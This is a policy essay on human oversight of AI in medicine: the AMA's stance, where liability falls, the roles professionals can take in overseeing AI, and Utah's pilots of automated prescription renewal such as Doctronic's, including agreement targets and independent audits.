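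At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, adopted a policy against letting AI systems replace physician review when insurers decide what to cover. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal, and it wants their AI tools audited every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or the guidelines. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs".

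*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework the AMA published in August 2026, makes physicians responsible for "balancing competing risks" and for decisions that reflect each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals". The AMA expects patients to keep relying on physicians for accountability that technology alone can't provide.

On this view, a professional has to answer for the decision, explain it and fit it to what the patient wants. She also has to hear objections, since a patient who learns the reasons for a refusal will often want to challenge them.

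Not all of these duties require a physician to approve every decision in advance. Somebody has to learn what the patient wants before choosing his dose, but a nurse could ask him. An explanation can come later if somebody knows the real reasons. When to hear an objection depends on whether anyone can undo the decision afterwards. Cigna could pay for van Terheyden's $350 blood test after his appeal, but a patient who objects after a haemorrhage is too late. An organisation can also answer for a decision if it can pay for the harm and can't disclaim the duty.

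The AMA represents physicians whose work is at stake, which is a reason to test its claims one duty at a time. The AMA concedes in its framework that the aim is not "to preserve every task physicians perform today".

### Blame without control

Critics of sign-off hold that it is unfair to blame someone for what she couldn't control. A pharmacist controls a dose only if she has the information, time and authority that a checkpoint requires. If she signs without them, she takes the blame for a decision that the developer and the hospital effectively made.

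The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots mishandled a plane they rarely had to fly by hand at that height. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish diagnoses the problem more than she proposes a policy, but her analysis suggests that investigators should also ask who designed the handover from autopilot to pilot.

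Even a reviewer with formal authority may not have a free choice. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), describes an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a late diagnosis if the tool was right.

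Suppose an AI tool recommends biopsies for 100 cysts that a doctor considers harmless, and she is right about 98 of them. If she always follows the tool, 98 patients have a biopsy they didn't need, and few of them will sue. If she always overrides it, two patients learn late that they have cancer, and their records contain her signed reasons for skipping the biopsy. Following the tool is safer for her, whether or not it is better for her patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Making developers share liability when a doctor reasonably follows their tool could shift some of that responsibility back.

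*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes how a large share of governance still falls to the clinician in the room, even though regulators can review a tool centrally and hospitals can test it locally. That clinician presumably knows the patient and the setting.

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. He also found that requiring this oversight can give agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and their vendors avoid accountability by blaming the human overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency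 could go ahead.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) write in *The Lancet* that an AI system can worsen existing inequalities on a large scale, and that even a well-supported reviewer who sees one patient at a time may not notice. If a dosing system gave older women slightly too little rivaroxaban, for example, each dose could look defensible by itself.

They propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat AI as one input to their deliberations, communities would have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The first remedy needs time, which they themselves say clinicians don't have. The other two answer the objection more directly because they don't depend on the individual reviewer.

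The objection is weaker when the reviewer had control. The lawyer in Mata v. Avianca could have looked up the cases he cited, so it was fair to fine him. Most reviewers fall between him and the Cigna doctors. In the controlled trials, people with the relevant information and enough time still missed many errors, and it seems harsh to blame one pharmacist for a mistake that most of her colleagues would also have missed.

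### If nobody signs

Removing the reviewer doesn't automatically make the developer responsible. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises an August article in JAMA Internal Medicine about Doctronic's automated prescription renewals in Utah. When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can turn to a named clinician, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. When the renewal is automated, responsibility is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service, and each can blame another.

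Doctronic's terms made this worse. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the company claimed in them that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its service does not create a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Because each renewal costs $4, the cap would nearly always be $200.

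The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and preserves the legal remedies of anyone it harms. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the damages cap for claims about renewals. The August article still describes terms that deny the relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Patients therefore keep their right to a remedy under the agreement, but the company's terms may make it hard to use.

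Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't worked out liability for AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". In an ordinary US malpractice case, the patient has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague and that this caused the harm. If most careful pharmacists would have missed the same wrong dose, the one who approved it may not have been negligent, and the patient would have to sue the hospital or the developer instead. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering its AI, but that helps a patient only if she can show that the company owed her a duty, which its terms deny.

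The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The person must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, although a court can presume these in some technically complex cases. One wrong dose wouldn't necessarily prove a defect, because even a good system sometimes makes mistakes.

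Putting a clinician's name on the prescription doesn't solve the problem either. HealthDay reports that Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each of its acne prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription. After the first 100 patients, no physician will check a prescription before it goes out. The named clinician could face questions about a decision she never saw if a patient complains about her.

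It would probably be fairest to make the organisation that runs the system liable by default, and to hold reviewers responsible only for decisions they really controlled. Patients would then have someone to make a claim against without a professional having to sign off on every dose, and hospitals could choose where professionals are most useful.

### Where to put the professionals

Professionals can influence an AI system's decisions in at least five roles, and each needs a different kind of power.

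| Role | Authority needed | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards for what the system may do and must check | The developer can't drop a requirement without the professionals' agreement or a public reason | Evidence on past harms, and colleagues from several specialties |
| Testing before release | Power to delay a launch or an expansion, and protection from dismissal for using it | Full access to the system, difficult test cases, and enough time |
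| Choosing which cases need review | Power to send more cases to people, even if this costs more | Error rates by type of case, and samples of the decisions nobody reviewed |
| Deciding contested cases | Power to refuse or change the action before it takes effect | The patient's record, a way to contact the patient, and time |
| Auditing outcomes | Power to suspend the system | Complete logs, follow-up of patients, and independence from the developer |

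Only the person who decides contested cases provides a checkpoint. She is also best placed to perform the duties in the AMA's argument, because she can ask the patient what he wants, explain the choice and reconsider it. Restricting her to these cases makes the workload manageable. Doctronic's system referred 28% of requests to physicians in its first five months. At that rate, 100,000 requests would produce 28,000 referrals, which would take about 2,300 hours to review at five minutes each. Reviewing every request would take 8,300 hours.

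The reviewer depends on the professionals who choose which cases she sees, because a dangerous request that the system treats as routine never reaches her. An auditor can find such requests afterwards, along with patterns like the underdosing of older women. The auditor shouldn't be the person who wrote the standards, since someone who forgot to require a check on kidney function is likely to forget it again when judging the results.

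Testers need real power more than extra expertise. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the launch didn't depend on their approval. A hospital could let a panel of pharmacists delay an update for two weeks, after which the hospital's leadership could go ahead only by overruling them in writing. A mistaken objection would do little harm, and there would be a record if the leadership was wrong to overrule the panel.

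### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah's pilots, professionals have had some part in all five roles, though usually as advisers. Before Doctronic's launch, clinicians reviewed its list of about 190 drugs and got several removed. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, and it reminded the board that its role is advisory.

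In response to the criticism, the AI office's May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and tightening the rules for rivaroxaban and two similar drugs. The system would have to ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures, and new use of aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and refer any patient who answered yes. The painkiller question could catch the ibuprofen missing from the 78-year-old's record, if he recognised it as an anti-inflammatory. The system would also need up-to-date lab results on file before releasing the drug. The first renewal would last 30 days, and a physician would reassess the patient's kidneys at about 90 days. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

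The office was less strict about medical records. Doctronic's system can use a record of which prescriptions a patient has filled, but this doesn't include lab results or doctors' notes. The office considered requiring the full record or a free video appointment with a clinician before any renewal, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and ask those who decline why. One argument against a requirement was that the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider might go without their medicine. That is a serious concern, because stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke.

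Its other argument was that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. This is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's requirement for lab results before releasing rivaroxaban. Nonalgorithmic notes that the list also includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine and a heart-failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

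Accounts differ on how many renewals physicians must approve in advance. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Nonalgorithmic describe 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. With 20 classes, that would mean 5,000 approvals instead of 250. In early July, the Associated Press reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

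A second company, Legion Health, has explicit targets for its renewals of psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first target allows at most four disagreements. A system whose true disagreement rate was 2% would meet it about 44% of the time, so much of the screening has to happen in the second stage. A physician who approved everything without reading would get any system through both stages, unless the state planted some unsafe renewals among the requests.

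Doctronic says its own results show no adverse events and 97% agreement, a rate that would miss Legion's first target. The comparison is rough because the drugs differ and a physician may disagree just because she wants a lab result. Nonalgorithmic cites state data showing that the AI system completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests from January through September. The rest may include referrals, ineligible requests and requests that patients abandoned.

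Even if none of those 600 renewals caused harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 200, because the upper 95% limit with no events in n cases is about 3 ÷ n. Doctronic also only has to report harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who has a stroke weeks later may not tell the company.

Independent auditing came late. In the spring, Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reported no plans for an independent evaluation. Utah has since recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's results. They flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number of renewals they reviewed, so the flag rate can't be calculated from its report, and a flag doesn't mean a patient was harmed.

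Utah has given professionals more influence over its newer pilots. Nolla met the licensing board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of its prescriptions. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. In October, the state signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools, with outside evaluators involved, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

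The AI office can end Doctronic's pilot agreement at any time and for any reason, while the licensing board can only recommend ending it. The agreement runs for 12 months from January 2026, so the office will soon have to decide whether to continue the pilot. It could set two conditions for any extension: the number of renewals the volunteers reviewed must be published, and the board must consent before physicians stop approving renewals for drugs such as rivaroxaban.
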